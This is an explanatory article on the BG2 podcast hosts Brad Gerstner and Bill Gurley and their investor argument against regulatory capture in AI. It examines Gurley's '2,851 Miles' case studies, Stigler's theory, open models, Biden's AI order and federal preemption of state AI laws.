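# BG2 Pod: Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley's investor case against AI regulatory capture

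## What is BG2, and what is regulatory capture?

BG2 is an American podcast about technology, markets and investing. Two investors, Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley, started it in January 2024 and named it after the initials they share. They mostly discuss company valuations, chips and the cost of data centres, but they have also argued about which AI rules the United States should have. Gurley began making his case before the podcast began, in a September 2023 talk about regulatory capture called "2,851 Miles". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its rules or its regulator that they serve the industry and not the public. Gurley warned in the talk that the leading AI companies wanted rules of that kind.

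### Format, history and guests

Podcast directories list the show under its full title, *BG2Pod with Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley*. Its producers describe it as a "bi-weekly conversation" on "all things tech, markets, investing & capitalism". Most episodes run an hour or more, and many end with a look at share prices. Podfriend and Liveradious reproduce the producers' episode notes, and Shortform publishes summaries.

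Shortform dates the first numbered episode to 25 January 2024. It mainly covered large technology companies' investments in AI start-ups and whether that money made the start-ups' valuations unreliable. Torstensson (2024), in *BG2Pod*, counted only two episodes by 11 February. In the fourth, on 7 March, the hosts discussed open and closed AI models and, according to Shortform's summary, the risk of regulatory capture. Later episodes covered tariffs, export controls on advanced AI chips (government limits on selling them abroad), Chinese AI models, Tesla's self-driving software and nuclear power.

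The best-known guests have run companies that sell or buy the computing power behind AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, appeared twice. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also appeared twice, the second time with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 31 October 2025. Michael Dell was a guest in July 2025, and other OpenAI managers appeared in June and September 2025 and in March 2026. Gurley was often absent from the biggest interviews. Gerstner and Clark Tang, a partner at Gerstner's investment firm, Altimeter, interviewed Huang both times.

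Gurley stopped appearing regularly on the show in October 2025. The notes to the 14 October episode list a segment titled "Bill Stepping Back to Write His Book", a reference to *Runnin' Down a Dream*, his book about building a career one loves. In the same episode, he and Gerstner argued for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, and the producers added a link to "2,851 Miles".

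Since then every host has come from Altimeter. Gerstner interviewed Nadella and Altman without Gurley, his colleague Apoorv Agrawal hosted the episodes of 23 December 2025 and 15 March 2026, and Gerstner returned with Tang for an episode about SpaceX's June 2026 stock-market listing. That makes four episodes in about eight months, compared with nearly two a month when Gerstner and Gurley hosted together. Anything said on BG2 after mid-October 2025 is better evidence of Gerstner's views than of Gurley's.

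### The hosts and what they own

Gurley described his career to Vogelstein in 2016 in *An Interview with Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley, MBA '93*. After business school in Texas, he started on Wall Street, where he spent three years analyzing the personal-computer industry. He moved to Silicon Valley in 1996, worked at Deutsche Bank on Amazon's first share offering, and joined the venture capital firm Benchmark in 1999. Benchmark deliberately stays small and invests in companies early. Its most famous investment under Gurley was $12 million in the ride-hailing company Uber in 2011; four years later, investors valued Uber at $62.5 billion. Gurley told Vogelstein that a venture investor should look for ideas "where the incumbents aren't going to play". Incumbents are companies already established in a market.

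By May 2023, Gurley had stepped back from Benchmark and moved to Austin (Mathews, 2023, *From his new home in Austin, legendary VC Bill Gurley opens up*). According to Mascarenhas, in *Benchmark's AI Pressure Test*, Gurley had not invested regularly for the firm in years but made a rare appearance to help win over the founder of Mercor, a start-up that hires people to train AI systems.

Benchmark's large AI holding is in Cerebras, which makes AI chips. The firm invested $268 million over several rounds, and its stake of about 8.1% was worth $3.2 billion at the offer price when Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). One Benchmark fund still held 9.3 million shares on 30 June 2026, according to Benchmark's *Schedule 13G*, and a separate filing shows that the fund distributed some of them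 to its partners. These figures are for the firm and do not show what Gurley personally owns.

Gerstner founded Altimeter in October 2008. *Ep 67* (Lonsdale, 2023) puts its starting capital at under $3 million and names Uber and the data company Snowflake among Gerstner's early picks. By June 2025 the firm managed about $12.7 billion, according to WhaleWisdom's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*. Unlike Benchmark, it buys listed shares as well as stakes in private companies. Gerstner also campaigned for Invest America, a scheme of investment accounts for newborn children, which Congress enacted in July 2025.

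Gerstner's firm, Altimeter, owns part of both leading American AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. It invested in OpenAI in October 2024 (ABC News, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*) and joined the next round, worth up to $40 billion, which Fortune (2025) covered the following April. It invested again in April 2026, in a round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding*). On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named Altimeter as one of four lead investors in a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

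On 16 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Gerstner told CNBC that Altimeter was ordering $5 billion of them. International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026) reported that this was five times the most he had previously committed to a public offering. Lange's *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment* (2026) quotes him saying of Anthropic and OpenAI in the interview, "We're major shareholders in both." The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The banks that run an offering may fill only part of an order, so the $5 billion is the amount Altimeter requested, not a confirmed holding.

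Altimeter also reports its US-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings* reproduces the filing for 30 September 2026, which the table compares with the June figures from Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*.

| Company | Shares, 30 June 2026 | Shares, 30 September 2026 | Value, 30 September 2026 | Part of reported portfolio |
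|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (AI chips) | 9.41 million | 10.01 million | $2.29 billion | 22.2% |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | 7.23 million | 5.95 million | $1.01 billion | 9.8% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | 1.43 million | 1.43 million | $0.65 billion | 6.3% |
| Amazon (cloud computing) | 2.43 million | 2.45 million | $0.61 billion | 5.9% |
| Microsoft (cloud computing) | 1.27 million | 1.18 million | $0.61 billion | 5.9% |

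Meta was the second-largest holding in September, at 11.9%. Both hosts' firms, Altimeter and Benchmark, funded Cerebras before it went public, according to Newcomer.

Gerstner also told CNBC that he had cut Nvidia from a large position to a small one over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026). This seems inconsistent with Altimeter's reported holdings, which rose from 7.6 million Nvidia shares for September 2025 to 10 million for September 2026. He may have sold in the six weeks before the interview, or offset the shares with short positions, which the form omits.

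Gerstner therefore has mixed financial interests in AI regulation. Rules that kept newcomers out would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which he expects to "capture the lion's share of the economic value". Rules that slowed the building of data centres or blocked chip exports would hurt his chip stocks. Gurley's interest is simpler, because a firm that makes its money by funding start-ups loses when it becomes harder for them to enter the market.

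### Stigler's theory of regulation

The modern economic idea of regulatory capture comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize. Economists had usually treated regulation as an attempt to fix market failures that sometimes didn't work. Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers, and proposed that industries, as a rule, seek it out and that it works mainly for their benefit.

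Industries seek help from the state because it can tax people and forbid them to trade, which no company can do. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power. The simplest is a cash subsidy, but a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, so an established industry tends to prefer control over entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. Once entry is closed, it may want the state to set prices, because competition among the existing firms would otherwise erode the gain.

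Regulation that favors sellers can pass in a democracy, even though buyers far outnumber them, because each seller has more at stake and sellers can organize more easily. Suppose a rule would bring ten firms $100 million a year each and cost 100 million customers $15 each. The customers lose $1.5 billion, the firms gain $1 billion, and the country as a whole is poorer. But each firm has good reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists, while a customer who spends an afternoon reading the bill gives up more than $15 worth of time. The ten firms can also see which of them is not paying its share of the campaign. Nobody can keep track of 100 million customers that way, so most leave the work to others and it does not get done. Mancur Olson set out this logic of small and large groups in 1965, and Stigler later applied it to regulators. Voting makes matters worse for the customers, because each vote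 covers thousands of questions and few people will switch parties over $15.

In return, the industry gives politicians what they need, which Stigler reduced to votes and resources. Resources include campaign money, fundraising help, and jobs for party workers. The industry has to give more when the policy hurts more voters enough for them to notice.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, and where railway journeys were so long that trucks hardly competed with them. States with better roads also had higher limits, which gave the public-interest explanation some support.

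Two points are easy to overlook when the theory is used in political arguments. First, Stigler thought that small firms within an industry usually did better through politics than in the market, since they too have votes and representatives; the losers are firms that do not exist yet. Second, concentrated interests have an advantage but can still lose, and the theory had trouble explaining their later defeats. Congress freed airline fares and routes from 1978 and then abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, and in the same period it passed environmental and safety laws that the affected industries had fought.

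### Capture by heavy rules and capture by weak ones

Capture can make rules more burdensome. Complying with a rule often costs a large company the same as a small one. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, so a $10 million bill for licences, audits and lawyers would take about 0.02% of it. The same bill would use up a start-up's entire $10 million funding round. An incumbent can accept such a rule, or even lobby for it, because it burdens smaller rivals more. This is the kind of capture Gurley has in mind.

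Capture can also leave rules weak or unenforced. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken regulation below what the law intended or the public interest requires. The Minerals Management Service, which inspected American offshore oil rigs, is a standard example. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted meals, trips and sports tickets from companies they oversaw. The government broke up the agency after that year's Deepwater Horizon disaster.

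Stigler's reasoning applies to both kinds of capture. If a safety rule would cost a few firms a lot and protect each member of the public only a little, the firms are again the better organised side, but this time they will spend their money on stopping or softening the rule. Close contact between AI executives and officials can therefore accompany either kind. Better evidence of which kind is under way is what the companies ask for in private, whom the final text exempts, and whether anyone enforces it. Applying the wrong remedy makes the problem worse, because capture that produces heavy rules calls for fewer and simpler ones, while capture that produces weak rules calls for a stronger and more independent regulator.

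### Open and closed models

Gurley fears for open models as well as start-ups. An open model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama 3 and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, all subjects of BG2 episodes. The hosts usually call such models "open source", although strictly that term means more than making the weights available. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. A start-up can alter and run an open model without asking or paying its developer. The developer gives up control in return, because it cannot recall weights that people have already copied, whereas it can refuse a customer of a closed model or withdraw the model. A law that made developers responsible for every later use of their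 models would therefore burden open models most, even if it never mentioned them.

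## What did Gurley argue in "2,851 Miles", and do his cases support it?

Gurley gave the talk at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference tied to the technology podcast *All-In*. The title is the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, described the audience shouting the talk's main line at Gurley's request: "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" TubeGraph, a site that summarizes videos, gives a fuller outline. The argument has four steps:

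1. Regulation usually ends up serving an industry's established companies, mainly by limiting entry and protecting prices, and society as a whole loses.
2. The leading AI companies are asking for regulation and warning officials about open models.
3. They do this because open models are the biggest threat to their lead.
4. A licensing agency for AI would therefore protect them, and because AI is becoming part of all software, Washington would end up running the software industry.

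Gurley spent most of the talk defending its opening claim, which he took from Stigler. He cited a 1999 Morgan Stanley report finding that landmark regulation tended to raise returns for an industry's largest companies. He also said that hardly anyone founded a bank in the United States after the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis. However, very low interest rates discouraged new banks in the same years. He relied mainly on four longer cases. To support the claim, each has to show that companies shaped the rules and that the rules did harm by being too strict.

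### City Wi-Fi

Tropos Networks, a start-up that Benchmark funded, made equipment that could cover a whole city with Wi-Fi. Gurley said "hundreds of mayors" were excited by it. Then Verizon and Comcast lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for a bill to protect their business. By Gurley's count, more than 22 states outlawed city-run broadband within two years.

"Outlawed" is too strong for Pennsylvania. The state let cities build such networks if they first offered the project to the incumbent, according to *Regulation and the Revolving Door*, a reply to the talk in the newsletter Forests Over Trees. This is still the kind of capture Gurley has in mind, since companies helped write a rule that kept a competitor out. Gurley (2009) noted in *Current Experiences and Trends*, his slides for a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) workshop, that the carriers made two inconsistent complaints.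 They said that city networks did not work, and also that the networks would hurt profits so badly that legislatures should ban them.

The laws explain less about what happened to the networks. Verizon agreed not to use the Pennsylvania law against Philadelphia, the city in Gurley's story, and the internet provider EarthLink built a network there with Tropos equipment. EarthLink gave up in 2008 because too few people subscribed. Some networks elsewhere did well. Gurley's 2009 slides list one in Oklahoma City that covered 555 square miles and ran 180 applications for the police and other city workers.

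The case also fits poorly with Gurley's later position on AI regulation. He complained that states had taken a decision away from cities at the request of large companies. Two years later, he argued on BG2 that federal law should preempt the states' AI laws.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress passed this law to increase competition and speed up new technology. Gurley said that the top four telecom companies instead raised their market share from 48% to 85% within about five years. Over ten years, the share of American venture capital going to telecom equipment fell from 15% to below 1%.

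But the Act was largely a deregulatory law. It removed legal barriers between local, long-distance and cable services, and it made the regional telephone monopolies lease parts of their networks to new competitors. Over the next decade, regulators approved mergers among the monopolies. Courts and the FCC also cut back the leasing duties, so any capture here worked by weakening rules.

Gurley's 2009 explanation fits this account better than the one in his talk. In his 2009 slides, he blamed a "strong oligopoly" of carriers for the retreat of venture capital and noted that the competitive carriers that used to try new equipment had disappeared. Many of those carriers had depended on the leasing rules. A start-up that sells network equipment has few possible customers when four companies own most of the networks.

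The two statistics are also hard to interpret. In 1996 most households could buy local telephone service from only one company, so when two regional monopolies merged, the top four companies' national share rose but customers in both regions had as many choices as before. The fall in venture funding included the crash of 2000 to 2002, which bankrupted many telecom companies and would have driven investors away under almost any law.

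The Act barred states from stopping "any entity" from offering telecom services, which might have protected city Wi-Fi. But in 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that this clause did not cover cities, and Pennsylvania passed its law later that year.

### Health records and Epic Systems

The 2009 economic stimulus offered doctors up to $44,000 each to adopt electronic health records. To collect the money, a doctor had to use certified software, and a federal office decided which features the software needed. Gurley said the required features closely matched the product of Epic Systems, the dominant vendor. Epic's chief executive, Judith Faulkner, had donated to Barack Obama and was the only company representative on the government's health-technology council. Start-ups usually enter a market with a simpler product that does a few things well, so Gurley called the long list of required features a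 "brick wall".

That mechanism is plausible, and it makes this case the closest of the four to AI, because officials decided what software had to do. The evidence that Epic arranged it is weaker. The law reserved one seat on the council for a software vendor, and Congress's audit office, not the White House, chose Faulkner to fill it. The rule was also a condition for a subsidy, so doctors could still buy uncertified software, though they gave up the subsidy and later faced cuts in their Medicare fees.

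Gurley's strongest-sounding evidence is his claim that the Justice Department fined Epic's smaller competitors $57 million and $145 million for lacking required features. The sums match settlements with Greenway Health in 2019 and Practice Fusion in 2020. The department accused Greenway of misrepresenting its software to get it certified. Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker to build alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. These penalties were for fraud and kickbacks, so they are little evidence of whether the feature list was too long. Practice Fusion was itself a start-up that had won many doctors with free software while the subsidies ran.

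### COVID tests

Gurley's last case compares rapid antigen tests in Germany and the United States. German scientists evaluated tests from 122 vendors and approved 96. Tests there cost about €0.75 each. In the United States, he said, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first resisted these tests and then left the market to three main vendors: Abbott, Quidel and Becton Dickinson. Timothy Stenzel, who ran the office that approved tests, had worked for Abbott.

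Summaries of the talk conflict over the American price. Summify's *All-In Summit* has pharmacies selling seven tests for $23.99, or $3.43 each, while a TubeGraph page gives 24, apparently dollars for a single test. Press reports from late 2021 put the price at about $12 a test or less. ProPublica's *Here's Why Rapid COVID Tests Are So Expensive and Hard to Find* describes the $23.99 product as a pack of two, and ASBMB's *Why you can't find cheap at-home COVID tests* gives a range of $14 to $24 for two. The federal government paid even less when it bought in bulk. HospiMedica reported a 2020 order of 150 million Abbott tests for $750 million, or $5 each, though these were for use by health workers. The table converts the German price at the late-2021 rate of about $1.13 to the euro.

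| Price | Per test | Compared with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Gurley's figure | $0.85 | 1 |
| US government bulk order, 2020 (HospiMedica) | $5.00 | 6 times |
| US wholesale, Quidel two-pack at $12 (ProPublica) | $6.00 | 7 times |
| US retail, cheapest two-pack at $14 (ASBMB) | $7.00 | 8 times |
| US retail, two-pack at $23.99 (ProPublica) | $12.00 | 14 times |

Half of the $12 was the pharmacy's markup. The German figure may also be unusually low, since ProPublica compared the price of a test in Germany to that of "a decent cappuccino". If a test in Germany cost €3, the American retail price would have been three and a half times as high. There was certainly a gap, because Abbott sold the same tests in Europe for a fraction of the American price.

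There is good evidence that the FDA's rules were too strict. ProPublica's *A Scientist Created A Rapid Test Just Weeks Into the Pandemic* describes E25Bio, a small company that submitted a test in March 2020. In a hospital trial, the test found 80% of the infections that a laboratory test found, and all of those in people with high viral loads, who are the most likely to infect others. That July the FDA asked for 90%. It lowered the requirement to 80% in late 2021, a year after closing E25Bio's application. By then the European Union had authorized 39 tests for home use and the United States had authorized 12.

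The evidence of capture is weaker. Stenzel had worked for Quidel as well as Abbott, and early in 2020 a call from him prompted Quidel to develop a test. An anti-monopoly group asked for an investigation. But Stenzel owned no shares in either company, denied favoring them, and pointed out that his office had recalled other tests made by both. The FDA also turned down a home test from Roche, one of the largest diagnostics companies in the world, because Roche had run part of its trials in Europe. Early in the pandemic, the agency had let antibody tests onto the market after a cursory review and dozens proved inaccurate, which gave it a reason for caution unrelated to Abbott.

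Public money also explains part of the difference. Germany initially bought 800 million rapid tests, and Britain delivered them free to people's homes, while American officials held off on large purchases because they expected vaccines to end the pandemic. But Meyer, Walt and Warner (2021), in *Europe too has a COVID testing crisis*, found that test kits were running short across much of the continent that December.

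Germany also regulated testing. A government laboratory checked the products independently, and 26 of the 122 failed. Germany's rules were easier to meet and open to any company, so the case supports better regulation at least as well as less regulation.

### Did Gurley pick cases that fit?

Only the Wi-Fi case clearly shows both capture and a harmful restriction on entry. In the health-records and COVID cases, the rules may have been too demanding, and incomplete evidence suggests that companies influenced them. The 1996 Act mostly counts against Gurley's argument.

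Even if all four cases held up, they could not establish a general rule. A reader of the newsletter Not Boring objected that Gurley concluded from a few egregious examples that all of Washington was bad, without mentioning any regulation that worked. Other readers pointed out that government money had helped build Silicon Valley and the internet. Regulation has also worked in Gurley's own field. Wi-Fi exists because the FCC set aside radio frequencies that anyone may use without a licence, and in 2009 Gurley travelled to Washington to ask for more of them.

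Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who would join OpenAI's board two months later, defended regulation at the same conference. Harvard Kennedy School (2023) lists the topic as regulation to create "frameworks in which freedom can flourish". According to Notescast's *All-In Summit* (2023), Summers compared regulators to police, who prevent crime by being present as well as by catching criminals. He cited reduced smog as an example and admitted that some regulation was excessive or crazy. The Not Boring reader took this as a correction of Gurley, but in the published summaries Summers does not name Gurley or discuss the four cases.

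In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, the entrepreneur and teacher Steve Blank accepted Gurley's account of capture but thought founders would draw the wrong lesson from it. Gurley had closed by saying that Silicon Valley succeeded because it was "so f–king far away from Washington, D.C." Blank replied that a start-up entering a regulated market cannot keep its distance from government and needs a lobbying strategy "from day one", a map of who influences whom, and investors who have fought regulatory battles before. Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX all broke into markets where the rules favored incumbents.

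The talk omits Uber, which is awkward because Gurley sat on its board. Taxi licensing is a textbook example of regulatory capture, and Uber beat it, although that took billions of dollars and years of political fights.

### The step to AI

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could withdraw a licence, and outside experts would audit the models. Mollman reported that Altman also said, "We don't wanna slow down smaller startups," but added that they and open-source projects would still need "to comply with things".

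Gurley showed the audience a headline about the hearing. He called the proposed agency an existential threat to Silicon Valley and likened it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which once controlled American nuclear power. He argued that if developers needed approval before releasing AI software, the software industry would resemble "big Pharma" or the military-industrial complex, and new companies would struggle to get funding.

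Gurley also questioned the companies' motives. He said the incumbents meeting with the government were "spreading a negative open-source message" because they knew that open models were their biggest threat. Mollman finds some support for this in a March 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping the company's models closed. Sutskever also expected open release to become plainly unwise as models grew more powerful. People can believe in a danger and profit from warning about it, so a commercial motive does not show that the warning is false. Gurley has a commercial interest too, since his firm funds the start-ups that open models would help, but that does not show he is wrong.

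Incumbents and open models also overlapped more than Gurley suggested. He named Mark Zuckerberg among the technology leaders who wanted regulation, yet the open model he praised as "super interesting" was Llama 2, from Zuckerberg's company, Meta.

Blank agreed with Gurley about AI and offered a better precedent than any of the four cases. In 1921 AT&T persuaded the government that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and it kept that position for 63 years. Blank suspected that the AI leaders had gone to Congress to lock in their lead in the same way.

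Such precedents predict what an AI licence would do only if the licence burdens newcomers more than the leaders. Altman's threshold would exempt most start-ups until they tried to build models as capable as OpenAI's, which is when they would begin to threaten OpenAI. The effect would then depend largely on how burdensome compliance was. A few weeks of testing would hardly matter to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but a review lasting years could put it out of business.

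For the analogy to hold, the leaders must also get the rule they want. Altman's testimony shows what he asked for in public, but in Pennsylvania the companies helped write the bill and the legislature passed it.

The hardest condition concerns how much harm a bad product can do. A weak Wi-Fi signal is a nuisance, and a test that misses an infection matters less if people can afford to test again the next day. In markets like these, keeping products out usually hurts the public more than letting a few bad ones in. AI-safety advocates believe that a mistake with a very capable model could be far worse, and impossible to reverse once anyone can download the weights. Gurley's cases cannot settle whether they are right, because none involves a product that might do damage on that scale. His comparison with the drug industry comes closer. Drug approval is slow and favors large companies, but it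 also kept the American market free of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

### Disclosure of political money

Gurley's main remedy was "massive transparency". OpenSecrets, a non-profit, voluntarily tracks money in politics, and he wanted the government to require this tracking and make it immediate: "Like the minute a check lands, everyone knows." He also wanted officials' meetings made public, tighter limits on moving between government and industry, and an end to *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed companies to spend without limit on independent political campaigning. He conceded that legislators would have to vote against their own interests.

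Faster disclosure would probably not have changed Gurley's cases much. American campaigns already report their donors, though with a delay, and Faulkner's donations were public. Comcast's influence in Pennsylvania was also public knowledge. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had called the company's chief lobbyist, David Cohen, the city's "most powerful unelected official". On Stigler's account, most voters ignore such facts because each voter has too little at stake, and earlier disclosure would not change that.

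Publishing meetings and draft amendments would do more. Journalists and rival companies have reason to read them, and could compare what an AI company says at a hearing with what it asks for in private. That would help expose companies seeking weaker rules as well as those seeking heavier ones.

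## What has the podcast argued about AI rules and compute?

Gurley brought the AI argument of "2,851 Miles" to BG2 in its first episode, in January 2024. In the conversation transcribed in A Letter Day's *Letter #151* (2024), he said some of the larger AI companies had attacked open source and "are telling regulators to try and disable it." He said he had never seen this so early in a market and that it disgusted him. Over the next two years, the show extended the argument to a federal order, a broadband programme and state AI laws. Gerstner argued that the country needs as much computing power as it can build, which sometimes conflicts with Gurley's argument.

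### Open models and the companies that pay for them

Gurley thought the closed labs had a technical reason to worry. Their models had improved largely by getting bigger, and he doubted this could go on forever. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had told him the labs might run out of new data to train on. If the best closed models stopped improving, the open models not far behind would catch up, and customers would have little reason to pay for closed ones. A lab that expected this would gain a great deal from a law against open models.

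Gerstner saw no sign of such a limit, and models have kept improving since. He also thought nobody could suppress open models, because Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta to releasing them and was assembling computing power equal to 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Gurley's broader case for openness is that ideas cost nothing to copy. His example was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind modern language models. He said OpenAI would not exist if Google had patented and controlled that design. Google did patent it, but published the paper and let rivals build on the design.

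In the same episode, both hosts said that start-ups could hardly compete at building leading models. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Google had made about $25 billion of venture investments in 2023, most of it in a few AI companies. Gerstner said that a founder without such a backer had "no chance", and Gurley called the business "a sport of kings." This weakens part of the capture argument, because if cost already keeps start-ups from building models as capable as OpenAI's, requiring a licence for such models takes little away from them. A law that cut off the open models richer companies build would hurt start-ups more.

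In July 2024, just after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, Gurley explained why a rich company would give a model away. He said large companies use open source defensively. Google gave away Android when Apple threatened to control smartphones, and later Kubernetes, a tool that makes it easier to move software out of Amazon's cloud. Meta did not want to depend on anyone else's AI. Gurley called the Llama release "phenomenal" for start-ups. But if he is right about the motive, the supply of open models depends on the strategies of a few large companies, and those can change without any new law.

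The episode of 7 March 2024 raised concerns but gave little evidence for them. According to Shortform's *Ep4. Tesla FSD 12, Imitation Learning Models* (2024), Gerstner feared that closed-model companies would lobby Washington against open models, and pointed to India. The Indian government had just told companies to seek permission before releasing under-tested models, a demand it dropped two weeks later. Gurley suggested that open models might already be too successful for such lobbying to work.

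### Who writes the rules?

By July Gurley was more definite. The published transcript of BG2's *Ep13. Silicon Valley’s Political 180, META AI, COVID Postmortem* does not label the speakers, but Gurley is clearly the one answering a question about his interest in regulatory capture. He said legislation "gets written by the incumbents." He also said the leading closed-model companies were spending more on lobbying than any start-up ever had, and were drafting language that ended up in European rules. Outspending start-ups doesn't take much money, and the comparison leaves out Meta, which released open models and had a far larger lobbying budget than OpenAI or Anthropic.

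Gurley's example was a $42 billion programme to bring broadband to rural America. He owns land in rural Texas, and said a phone company would dig a two-mile trench through rock to give him a fourth line, because the government covered its costs plus a 30% profit. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, could connect the same ranch with an antenna that might cost $250 in bulk. But he said the landline companies had written the rules and had disqualified Starlink because very heavy rain might interrupt it for five minutes a year. He cited FCC member Brendan Carr, who said the programme had so far connected nobody.

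Parts of this story need correcting. Congress created the programme in 2021 and gave it to the Commerce Department, not the FCC. The department's rules strongly preferred fibre and did not count satellite service as reliable broadband, but they let states pay for satellite where fibre would cost too much. Carr's figure was right because the states were still getting their plans approved. As with health records, the rules restricted only who could receive public money, so any rural household could still buy Starlink throughout.

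Gurley was right about the expense. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the preference for fibre. The states' revised plans gave satellite companies a larger role and left roughly $20 billion unspent. Fibre carries more data and lasts for decades, but those benefits probably don't justify laying it to every isolated ranch.

Gurley also said he would trust a rule if it were written on behalf of citizens by people at the agency who understood the subject and had no conflict of interest. He thought this "very hard to do" and planned to fund research into how other countries manage it. It is especially hard in AI because many of the people who best understand the leading models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. An agency that turns them all away loses their expertise, but hiring them invites the suspicion that Gurley directed at the FDA's Timothy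 Stenzel.

Gerstner, who had been spending a lot of time on Capitol Hill, concluded instead that Silicon Valley had to engage with Washington to fight the incumbents. He admitted that some of those incumbents were now AI companies with closed models. He told Gurley that the talk had reached members of Congress, who were "on the lookout for regulatory capture."

### Did Biden's order limit the size of models?

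In the same conversation, one host, probably Gerstner, said that President Biden's executive order on AI was an attempt "to limit the number of flops and model sizes" before the industry got started. Flops here are the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set no such limit. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share their safety test results. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. A company that filed its reports could train a model of any size and release it without approval. Model size appears only in the order's definition of the models it covers, which have "at least tens of billions of parameters."

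The threshold was also higher than any open model had reached. A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, which the hosts praised in the same episode, Meta's figures give:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta could have used two and a half times as much compute without having to report the training run.

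The hosts had better reason to worry about rules that might follow. The Commerce Department could change the threshold, and a government that collects reports may later demand approval. The order also told the department to study the risks of open models. On 30 July 2024, five days after the episode came out, the department advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for now.

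In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

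### State laws and federal preemption

Gurley and Gerstner argued for federal preemption on 14 October 2025, and Gerstner raised it again with Altman and Nadella on 31 October in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*. Gerstner regretted that Congress had removed a preemption clause from that summer's budget law, and blamed "doomerism" in Washington. Altman said he did not know how OpenAI was supposed to comply with Colorado's AI Act. Nadella came closest to Gurley's reasoning when he said that Microsoft and OpenAI would "figure out a way to navigate this" but that people founding a start-up would struggle.

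The point about cost is sound, because a start-up that sells software online can have customers in every state from its first day. If 50 different laws each required $50,000 of legal work, the start-up would owe $2.5 million before it had earned anything.

Gerstner's example, however, was poor. He said that the Colorado law "creates this whole new class of litigants", because anyone could claim that a chatbot had discriminated against them. But the Act gave individuals no right to sue, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in certain decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. He also expected it to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado had postponed it to June two months before the interview. California's law hardly affects start-ups because it has a revenue threshold.

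Gerstner said he was not against regulation and wanted "agreed upon regulation at the federal level". The clause he missed would not have provided that. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to money from the broadband programme that Gurley had criticized, so that states regulating AI risked losing funds. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

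Anyone who accepts Gurley's argument also has reason to be suspicious of preemption. In 2023 he told his audience to be wary when the leading AI companies ask for a law, and here the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, were asking for one. Gerstner, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, did not press them on this. Nadella's point about start-ups is sound regardless of who makes it, but it supports replacing 50 sets of state rules with a single federal set. A ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them would suit a company that wants weak rules.

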